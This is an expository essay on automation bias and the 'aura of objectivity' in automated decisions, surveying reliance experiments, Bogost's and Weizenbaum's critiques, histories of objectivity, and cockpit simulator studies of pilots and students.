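# Why people trust automated decisions as objective, and what happens when they do

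## What over-trust in automated decisions is and how it is measured

An automated decision is one that a computer makes, or that a person makes based on a computer's output. A spam filter decides alone, but a bank employee who sees a credit score still chooses whether to grant the loan. A system that only advises, as in the loan example, is called a decision aid. People who use decision aids, and people affected by the decisions, often assume the output is neutral and correct because it came from a computer. This impression, called the aura of objectivity, can lead them to act on output that other evidence contradicts. Psychologists began studying the problem in aviation and medicine decades before the current wave of AI, and pilots in cockpit simulators were among the first subjects. Researchers have also documented the reverse, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

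An algorithm is, strictly, the step-by-step procedure that a computer program carries out, but Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggests thinking of it roughly as the program itself. The programs behind automated decisions work in different ways. A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "pay a fixed amount if the applicant earns below a set limit and has two children". A statistical score combines weighted facts about a person, such as missed payments and years at one address, into a single number that stands for a risk or a rank. A learned model uses patterns instead of rules written by people. Developers give a computer many past cases, and it extracts the patterns that best predict the outcome.

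A program that learns from past decisions can repeat the judgements behind them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had done so.

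### The vocabulary

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a widely used definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cashier shows the bias when he insists on the price on the till without checking the shelf label the customer is pointing at.

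Over-trust in automated decisions leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been reliable so far. For example, a household might stop reading its meter after ten years of correct electricity bills. Complacency is hard to separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the two mostly separate literatures and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency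 and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by type of failure, saying that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice brings out complacency.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. For example, a traveller might ignore the route on her phone but take the same route when a taxi driver suggests it. Experiments have found both this and the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm.

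The goal is appropriate reliance rather than over-trust, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A driver relies appropriately on a navigation app if she follows its good directions but ignores it when it routes her into a flooded street. Here, an override is any human decision that departs from the system's output, and human review is a check by a person before or after the output takes effect.

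### Belief, habit and convenience

When a bad output goes through unchallenged, commentators tend to say that people "trusted the computer". That phrase runs together at least three things.

A person may believe that computers are objective. To a teacher reading a software report on a student's essay, "AI content: 87%" looks precise and technically authoritative. According to *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, the figure can look that way even to users who know that such detectors make mistakes.

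People can get into the habit of not checking an automated system without having any opinion about computers. A nurse confirms a dose without checking it because the last two hundred this week were correct and four patients are waiting. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks going at once, and their shift is nearly over.

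An institution may also rely on automated output because it is convenient. Suppose a benefits office has cut its investigators and now uses a score to pick out suspicious claims. It has reasons to keep acting on the score even if no employee believes in it. Employees may also approve a score they think is worthless, because overriding it takes time and exposes them to blame. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that staff may rubber-stamp an output because they lack time, context or skills, and that some follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

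Belief, habit and convenience call for different remedies. A training day on computer error might weaken a belief, but it does little for a nurse with four patients waiting and nothing for a clerk whose targets allow ninety seconds a file. Evidence of belief comes from what people say and whether they would give the same advice less weight if it came from a colleague. Evidence of habit comes from whether people checked, and how that changed with workload and the system's record. Evidence of convenience comes from staffing levels, internal memos and who would have had to pay for a correction. In several of the cases that follow, more than one of the three was at work. Laboratory experiments help mostly with belief and habit, since volunteers have no department to protect.

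### When deference is reasonable

Most deference to computers is sensible. Someone who gets 80 cases in 100 right on her own should always follow a system that gets 90 right, unless she can tell which ten it got wrong. Checking also takes time that she could spend elsewhere. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found that participants made both omission and commission errors, but also that they made far fewer prescribing errors when the software raised a correct alert. A clinician who ignored the software to avoid automation bias would lose that benefit.

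Deferring to an automated system is an error when a person sets aside evidence about the case that the system lacked, such as a receipt the customer is holding. It is also an error to assume that a system's good record applies to cases unlike those the record is based on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a usually reliable model that is given an image unlike its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, so the busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Sometimes nobody has measured how often the system is right, and its users have assumed a figure.

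When an automated system has a good record, people have less reason to check it and less practice at spotting its failures. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation.

### Measuring reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure over-trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People can say they trust a system a lot when it merely agrees with them, and some people have to rely on a system they distrust.

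Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore used a two-step procedure in which participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Because researchers know the true answer, they can check whether participants switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and whether they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. When a participant's first answer matches the AI's, their final agreement shows little about whether they can tell good advice from bad.

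Other researchers directly measure how people check automated decisions. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated aid, recorded participants' clicks, the pages they opened and the time they spent on the underlying information.

Whether a human reviewer improves an automated system's decisions depends mostly on how often she catches its errors and how often she overrides its correct outputs. In an invented example, a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. The reviewer catches and corrects 40% of the 100 errors, or 40 cases, but wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, or 45 cases. That leaves 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 correct decisions, five fewer than if she had approved everything unread.

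If she catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs, the number of correct decisions is 900 + 100*c* − 900*w*. Her review increases that number only if *c* is more than nine times *w*.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Cases put right | Cases spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 901 |
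| 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 922 |
| 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 925 |

If the reviewer lowered her rate of wrong overrides from 5% to 2%, she would decide 27 more cases correctly. To get the same gain only by catching more of the system's errors, she would have to raise her catch rate from 40% to 67%.

The factor of nine comes from the system's accuracy (900 right decisions for every 100 wrong), so the same reviewer can greatly improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of a good one. If the system gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and she corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 5% of its right decisions, the total rises to 785. If it gets 990 right, the same rates lower the total to about 945.

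The reviewer in the example agrees with the system in 915 of 1,000 cases. An auditor can learn almost nothing from that rate about whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping, because the number of correct final decisions could be anywhere from 815, if all 85 overrides were wrong, to 985, if all were right. For yes-or-no decisions, the useful test is whether more than half of the overrides are right, and here 40 of the 85 were.

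These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the 40 repaired cases are families who would have lost their income and the 45 spoiled ones are small overpayments, the review was well worth having. With these numbers, the review does more good than harm once a repaired case matters about 13% more than a spoiled one.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured these same two rates, as undercorrection (the share of errors missed) and overcorrection (the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected), in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a statement of a year's emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements by hand to control the errors. Of the seven statements that counted towards the score, four were wrong. Someone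 who accepted them all would have scored 43%. Participants averaged about 67%, so review was much better than accepting everything, as one would expect when more than half the statements were wrong.

Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they called a statement wrong. They missed more errors than the other participants, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct statements. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the two groups did not differ once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. Counting only the missed errors would have made the extra work look harmful.

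### The evidence in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. They define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They attribute it to people overlooking signs of error, believing the system's judgement is better than their own, and generally preferring mental shortcuts. One of their main pieces of evidence is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people corrected the AI less when correcting took effort and when they held a favourable view of AI. These results fit the distinction between habit and belief fairly well, since both affected people's corrections in the same experiment.

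Bengio and colleagues also write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested a version of that claim by making the first three statements either all correct or all incorrect, and found no effect on the seven that followed.

Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". Their caution is justified, since they cite only one review for this claim, from 2017, years before chatbots came into wide use. Newer work supports the claim unevenly.

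The evidence is strongest for the effect of the task. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors that were mistyped figures, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. It also matters whether people are doing their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four of those, experts did something close to their own work, and the studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker signs of it. Many of the others paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also used lay people, so the laboratory figures may well overstate over-trust among professionals, though these studies are too few to establish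 this.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that the bias is stronger when the interface encourages clinicians to accept recommendations by default, without giving a reason or checking for themselves. Time pressure and rare or ambiguous cases make it worse.

Accountability has the least support of the three in this newer work. In *Check the box!*, participants warned about system errors clicked on one layer of detailed information an average of 22 times in the first task, compared with 12 in the control group. Those told that they were responsible for the decision clicked 15 times. Each group had only about thirty people, and their click counts varied widely, so the difference between 12 and 15 may be noise. An experimenter's reminder is also a milder form of accountability than having to answer to a patient or a court.

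## Ian Bogost's "The Cathedral of Computation" and the critique of computed objectivity

Experiments like those of Beck and colleagues measure what people do with a computer's output, but they don't explain why the output seems authoritative. Critics of technology have written about that question for half a century, mostly in essays and histories. Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor of media studies at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took it up in *The Cathedral of Computation*, a much-reposted essay published in *The Atlantic* in January 2015. He claims that people have come to treat computers roughly as believers treat a god, and that the word "algorithm" helps them do it.

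### The argument of the essay

Bogost starts from phrases he found in the press and in talks, such as "Algorithms rule the world". He suggests replacing the word "algorithms" with "God" whenever someone uses it, and asking whether the meaning changes. The example then becomes "God rules the world", which is an ordinary sentence. Bogost concludes that our "algorithmic culture", a term he takes from the communication scholar Ted Striphas, is "not a material phenomenon so much as a devotional one".

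This test doesn't establish devotion to algorithms. "Money rules the world" and "Bacteria rule the world" also pass it, and nobody worships bacteria. One of Bogost's own examples fails it. "Google announced a change to its God" makes no sense, because people who talk about Google changing its algorithm know that a company made it and can alter it. The test mostly picks out sentences that attribute great power to an algorithm and leave out whoever runs it, which is a habit of speech worth noticing.

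The rest of the essay depends less on religion. Bogost thinks "algorithm" has become a metaphor that hides how computing systems work, one of a long series of such metaphors. The writer Nicholas Carr observed that people once described their brains as running "like clockwork" and later as operating "like computers". Each generation believes its own comparison is literally true. Bogost points out that Carr does this too. After warning about computer metaphors, Carr immediately claims that software changes the brain itself, and cites neuroscience as if that settled the matter. Bogost sees the algorithm as a special version of the older machine metaphor, in which the machine is a computer that follows a step-by-step procedure. People then imagine the procedure as short, clean and perfect.

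Bogost contrasts this picture with actual systems, beginning with factories. He points to Michael Wolf's photographs of toy factories in southern China, where people do by hand much of the work that a shopper might imagine silent robots doing. Amusing Planet's *Chinese Factory Workers And The Toys They Make* (2012) describes one photograph of three women painting tiny footballs one by one. Google Maps also depends on more than software, and Bogost lists satellites, roof-mounted cameras, the cars people drive to take the photos, data networks and privacy law among the things it needs.

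Netflix, the example with the most reporting behind it, offered a million-dollar prize for a better program to recommend films and closed the competition in 2009. According to Bogost, the resulting method didn't improve Netflix's performance very much, and the company turned to very narrow genres such as "Emotional Hindi-Language Movies for Hopeless Romantics". The journalist Alexis Madrigal collected more than 76,000 of these genres from the site, and Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice president, told him how the company produced them. Netflix trains people to watch films and tag each one for qualities such as sexual content or how fully the plot resolves. A program then matches the tags to what a customer has watched before. Bogost writes that "only a zealot would call the end result an algorithm".

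Bogost is right about the labour, but his verdict goes too far. The taggers decide how sad a film is, but they don't choose what to show a particular customer, and nobody checks that choice before she sees it. This hardly matters for films, but it does for loans. Dozens of people may have chosen the factors in a credit score, cleaned the records and set the cut-off without anyone looking at the applicant the bank turned down. Telling her that many people shaped the system would be true, but it may leave her with the false idea that a person considered her case.

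Bogost thinks the loose talk matters because it leads to two errors. The first is to regard whatever computers do to society as inevitable, which in Bogost's terms turns computers into gods and lets the people who chose it escape responsibility. The second is to forget that computer systems each offer only one limited view of the world, which "treats their outputs as scripture". Michael Sacasas quotes the passage in his reply to the essay in The Hedgehog Review.

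The aura of objectivity covers only the error of treating a program's output as scripture. Believing that nobody can stop the program is a separate error, and people can make either one without the other. A union official may think that a scheduling program produces rubbish and still believe that nobody can stop it, while a caseworker may accept every score on her screen and still vote to abolish the scoring.

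Bogost's insistence on the people hidden behind computation is a good answer to the belief in inevitability. Porchlight Books' *Against Platforms* makes the same point more politically, arguing that every line of code has an author, every author has a manager, and the manager has a bottom line. This is almost literally true of a rule-based benefits formula. Nobody wrote the particular rule behind a learned model's output, but people still chose the examples and can change the system. In 2015, Google Photos tagged a picture of two Black people as gorillas. No programmer had written that rule, but staff removed the tag within about a day of the complaint, and Google's engineers addressed the wider problem by blocking the program from labelling most non-human primates.

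Bogost explains the scripture error by comparing programs to caricatures. A program keeps some features of a complicated thing and drops the rest, as the game *SimCity* does with town planning. Players know this, and a mayor would be foolish to plan a real city with the game. He thinks people don't keep this in mind when they use Google or Facebook.

Afflictor's *Algorithms Are Simplifications, Or Distortions* objects that such distinctions matter little to someone losing their livelihood to the numbers. The objection is fair, but it assumes Bogost is saying that algorithms don't work, which he doesn't quite say. He grants in his closing lines that they influence the world, "sometimes profoundly", and says that a culture with computers in it might be all right.

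### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Almost fifty years earlier, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tried to dispel the same mystique by explaining how a program worked. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described software that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program searches the user's sentence for keywords and tries the templates attached to them. One template looks for "you" followed at some point by "me", and splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule discards the opening words and puts the third piece into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules work with any verb, even an invented one. When the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

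Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about its subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they were supplying the background knowledge and insight they found in the program. He hoped that anyone who read his explanation of it would think "I could have written that" and lose interest.

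Many people stayed interested. Weizenbaum was shocked that users wanted private conversations with the program and that therapists suggested automated therapy, according to lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*.

The reactions to ELIZA are better evidence than headlines because they are things people did, although nobody counted how many users reacted this way. They show that people credited the program with understanding them, which is different from believing it was objective. ELIZA hardly ever stated a fact, so users had little to accept wrongly. People can confide in a program without trusting its accuracy, and the reverse is also possible, as when a pilot trusts an altimeter.

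In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum goes much further than he did in the ELIZA paper. Carr, writing for Edge, summarises the book as arguing that computers impose a mechanistic point of view on their users and crowd out more human ones. Carr also quotes Weizenbaum's observation that once an organisation has built a computer deeply enough into its structure, it can't remove the computer without wrecking the whole.

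Weizenbaum also wanted to keep some decisions away from computers. University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples, and one of his reasons was that nobody can fully understand a large AI program. The lecturer uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example, since a person may know how it works in general and still be unable to explain a particular move. According to The Attic's *JOE AND ELIZA*, Weizenbaum called the idea of a computer serving as a judge "a monstrous obscenity".

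Weizenbaum's objection differs from Bogost's. Bogost says that people misunderstand what computers are, which better information could in principle correct. Weizenbaum would object to a computer judge even if everyone understood it and its sentences were more accurate than a human's. A study showing that a risk score outperforms judges would be relevant to whether people should accept the score without question, but it wouldn't answer Weizenbaum's objection.

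The book does contain one story about the aura itself. Weizenbaum writes that during the secret bombing of Cambodia, the Pentagon set its computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones, and that senior officials with access to the false reports believed them because they came from the computer. But officials have also believed false secret reports typed by hand, and Weizenbaum has no comparison to show that the computer made the difference.

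### Objectivity before computers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his main cases is the United States Army Corps of Engineers. In the 1930s Congress began to require that the benefits of flood-control projects exceed their costs, and in the following decades railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures. The Corps responded by making its methods of cost-benefit analysis increasingly uniform. French state engineers had also calculated costs and benefits in the nineteenth century, but as members of a secure elite they could treat the results as one aid to their own judgement.

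In Porter's account, officials can rely on a number without believing it is right. They use it for convenience, because it protects them to be able to say they followed the rule. If so, we should expect scores wherever officials are weak and exposed to complaint, whatever the staff think about computers. Porter's history also makes the demand for rules look more reasonable than Bogost's essay does, because even a crude points system is an improvement if a housing officer has been giving flats to his friends.

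Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, in *Objectivity* (2007), trace a narrower ideal, which they call mechanical objectivity, through scientific atlases, the collections of standard images for a field. Eighteenth-century atlas makers typically drew an idealised specimen, correcting the irregularities of any real one. During the nineteenth century many scientists came to see such corrections as a vice and looked for procedures, such as photography, that would keep the observer's wishes out of the image. The physicist Arthur Worthington had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, they were lopsided, and he realised he had been tidying up what he saw. In the twentieth century scientists again gave more room to trained judgement, because an untouched image is of little use to someone who can't read it.

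Objectivity in this sense means that nobody interfered, not that the result is correct. A photograph can be untouched and still be blurred. The aura of objectivity is persuasive largely because people confuse the two and assume that an output must be right if no person's moods or friendships affected it. The British medical school's admissions program was unaffected by moods, but it still discriminated against women.

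danah boyd and Kate Crawford applied a similar criticism to large data sets in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). They define big data partly as a mythology, a belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Their case against it is practical. Someone has to decide which records to keep when cleaning the data. A huge collection of Twitter messages still describes only Twitter accounts, and some people have several accounts while some accounts belong to no person at all. Collecting more messages of the same sort does nothing to fix this. Bogost makes the complaint in passing, writing that data has become "just as theologized as algorithms".

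### Sacasas's reply

Bogost argues that science was supposed to challenge faith but, with the worship of algorithms, has become "a new type of theology". Sacasas agrees with him about the two errors but disputes his history. He draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* that Western technology and Christianity had grown together since about the year 1000. Noble meant this literally. Many of the inventors he studied wanted religious things from machines, such as survival after death, and one artificial life researcher said he felt like God to the universes he created. On this view, the Enlightenment kept technology's religious hopes but renamed them, so that Providence became Progress and Heaven became Utopia.

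Bogost wants readers to recover the Enlightenment's scepticism, but Sacasas replies that the Enlightenment helped carry the religion of technology forward. If Noble is right, there is no earlier, sober attitude to technology for readers to recover, which weakens Bogost's remedy.

The people Noble cites, though, are mostly inventors and prophets of technology. Their hopes for immortality do little to explain why a clerk approves a case based on a risk score, since she can do so without sharing those hopes. Sacasas argues that projects as expensive as space flight may need something like religious devotion behind them. But his own example is the Moon landing, which he connects with the Cold War, and rivalry between states seems enough to explain much of that spending.

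The disagreement also matters more for the history of ideas than for automated decisions. Sacasas calls the belief in inevitability the "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* villains who tell their victims that resistance is futile. Like Bogost, he dislikes it because people who think a technology is unstoppable don't ask who decided to introduce it.

### Talk, attitude and evidence

Almost all of Bogost's evidence of devotion consists of things people said or wrote. The headlines show that journalists use "algorithm" loosely, but not that they or their readers believe a computer's output over other evidence. "The algorithm buried my post" may be shorthand, just as people say that the sun rises while knowing that the Earth turns. Bogost also quotes the media scholar Lev Manovich, who calls software a layer that permeates contemporary societies, and treats the claim as a well-delivered sermon.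 Yet he later concedes that Manovich is right about how widespread computers are.

If the attitude is real, it should change what people do. Suppose two groups of loan officers receive the same wrong estimate of an applicant's income, and both have the applicant's payslip. One group is told the estimate came from a computer, the other that it came from a colleague. If the first group accepts it more often, that is evidence of the attitude. If both accept it equally often, they may have been too busy to check the payslip. Researchers have run many experiments that change only the supposed source of advice. In some, people relied more on advice attributed to a computer, and in others they relied more on advice attributed to a person.

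Bogost's claim about hidden labour suggests another test. If he is right, people who are told about the film taggers and the camera cars should defer less to automated decisions. If they don't, the metaphor was not sustaining their deference. The evidence so far is mixed. Beck and colleagues' finding about people with a favourable view of AI fits Bogost's argument, but teachers can be impressed by an AI-writing detector they know to be fallible.

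A larger gap in the essay is that it gives no way to distinguish trust based on reverence from trust based on experience. Someone may follow Google Maps because it got her home yesterday, and statistical rules often do beat experts. Calling this kind of trust theology doesn't explain it, because it rests on a track record.

In *Algorithms Are Redrawing the Space for Cultural Imagination*, Finn writes that algorithms "get it wrong far too often" to make a believable case for transcendent truth, but that people find them seductive anyway. He partly explains this by noting that people adapt themselves to machines, for instance by changing how they speak so that a computer can follow. People often do this in everyday life, but it cuts against the religious reading, because someone who speaks slowly to a voice assistant expects it to mishear.

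Bogost's lists of parts are little help in reading an output once one has stopped taking it on faith. Knowing that a map relies on satellites and camera cars doesn't tell a driver which turn to doubt. *Do Digital Humanists Need to Understand Algorithms?* (Schmidt, 2016) responds to Bogost by separating an algorithm from the transformation its steps are meant to achieve. For example, a reader has to know what alphabetical order is to use an alphabetical index, but she doesn't need to know how the computer sorted it.

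Schmidt's main example is Syuzhet, a program that draws the emotional ups and downs of a novel as a curve. It smoothed the curve with a filter based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique that breaks a signal such as a musical note into repeating waves. The technique assumes that the signal repeats forever, so it forces the end of a novel's curve to meet the beginning. The curve for Madame Bovary therefore shows her as well off after her death as before her infidelity. Schmidt admits that he had never read the book. He picked it because he could predict from this assumption that the curve would be wrong for any novel ending in ruin or great good fortune. By his account, nobody had noted the problem in the program's first two months.

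This seems a better remedy than general disbelief, because it tells the user which outputs to doubt. It works less well for learned models, because a model that has extracted millions of patterns from past cases may not rest on any assumption that someone could state, as the Fourier transform's can be in one sentence. Weizenbaum's worry about incomprehensible programs applies fully to such models.

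### The critique since ChatGPT

Chatbots have renewed critics' interest in Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* uses ELIZA and Weizenbaum's 1976 book to interpret ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. It suggests that OpenAI chose a chat format because the model could take on personas, though the company has not fully explained the choice. Willison (2026) reposted Weizenbaum's remark that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

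The comparison with ELIZA holds for the feeling of being understood. But ELIZA made almost no claims about the world, while a current chatbot will sympathise with a user's divorce and explain the tax consequences in the same reply. Researchers could test whether the sympathy makes people check the tax advice less by giving the same wrong answer in a warm and a flat tone and counting how many people accept it.

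Bogost returned to the subject in *The Atlantic* in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, with *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think*. He advised readers to treat the program as a toy rather than a tool, repeating the *SimCity* argument. The advice made more sense for that model than for its much more capable successors.

Bogost complained in 2015 that computing systems, apart from games, aren't presented as the caricatures they are. Chatbot companies now come close to admitting this with a permanent notice near the text box that the system can make mistakes. If his diagnosis is right, the notice should make users check the output more. But they may stop noticing it after the first week, much as a nurse stops reading the label after two hundred correct doses.

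## Cockpit simulator experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists tested a reminder to check a computer's output on students in a simulated cockpit. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described how airliners had come to carry computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed faults, and recommended or carried out decisions. Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, thought these computers might replace some human errors with new ones. They brought the term "automation bias" into use for the tendency behind the new errors, which they divided into errors of omission and commission.

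### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their best-known student experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events across the eight flights, about one every 40 seconds.

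Half the students had a monitoring aid in a corner of the screen that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. The unaided students never saw the six wrong instructions, and their figure for those events is calculated by subtraction from their other scores.

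| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

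The aided students still did better overall because the aid was right so often. On these figures, their advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five, assuming they checked it no more closely than they did here.

The unaided students' 3% miss rate probably makes them look more attentive than they were, because the researchers counted any button press as noticing on the six events that the aid missed, even if it was the wrong button. These students responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. But the researchers scored both groups by the same rule, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the large gap between them.

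### Pilots and the false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft for a living, and so had more reason to be careful than students flying for course credit. In some simulated flights, the automation failed to carry out a command correctly, such as a change of altitude. The pilots missed more than half of these failures.

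While flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the pilots also received a false computer message that an engine was on fire. They could have checked five other indicators, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet in a questionnaire, pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that an engine was on fire.

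When asked afterwards how they had decided, about two thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. They seem to have filled in the missing signs from what they knew about engine fires. They may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or never looked and supplied the details later. Either way, an investigator who asked whether they had checked could have got a sincere but wrong answer.

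Caution probably explains some of the shutdowns, since ignoring a real fire can destroy an aircraft, while a pilot can usually land safely after shutting down one healthy engine. But it doesn't explain the false memories well, because a pilot who had knowingly acted on a single doubtful message would have no reason to falsely remember others.

### Reminders, training and a second pair of eyes

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person reduces automation bias, Skitka's group had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. All had an imperfect aid like the one in the first experiment. In each pair, the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

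Students who flew in pairs made as many omission and commission errors as those who flew alone. Showing half the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must check every instruction, rather than that they could.

One form of training did help students reject wrong instructions. The researchers told some students that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error and explained how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000 with the same conclusions.

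Even the students with this training followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They were also tested soon after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a year of uneventful flights.

The finding about pairs is weaker evidence about real crews, because two students who have just met, one of them busy with arithmetic, lack the routines that airline pilots learn for checking each other. A parallel simulation at NASA used crews of professional pilots, and they made the same errors. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate these errors, but not whether a second pilot reduces them.

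The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this didn't significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

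Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a clearer result with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The pilots may have responded less because they already answered for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instruction would add little. In *Check the box!*, too, a warning about system errors increased checking more than a reminder of responsibility did.

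### Failing to look or preferring the computer

The students in the first experiment don't seem to have thought too highly of the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. They knew that the gauges were always accurate, but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Skitka saw two possible explanations for commission errors. People might look at the gauges and then give them less weight than the computer's message, or they might never look. To separate the two, she gave 200 students written scenarios in which they couldn't miss the conflicting evidence. In one, a flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Other students read about a car that might be overheating or a nuclear reactor that might need an emergency shutdown.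 Each scenario stated how often the computer and the gauges were right, and Skitka varied these percentages from one choice to the next.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't look for other evidence before they act.

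If she is right, we can explain the cockpit errors without assuming that the students saw the aid as objective. Students who are busy with the joystick may press the button the aid names because the message is in front of them and checking the gauge would take another second, even if they think the aid is mediocre.

The scenarios don't rule out the aura, though. If the aura is an exaggerated idea of how often computers are right, telling people the true percentage removes it before the test begins. The gauges are also machines, so a student who revered machines in general would have had no reason to prefer the computer to them. None of these cockpit experiments compared a computer's wrong message with the same message from a colleague.

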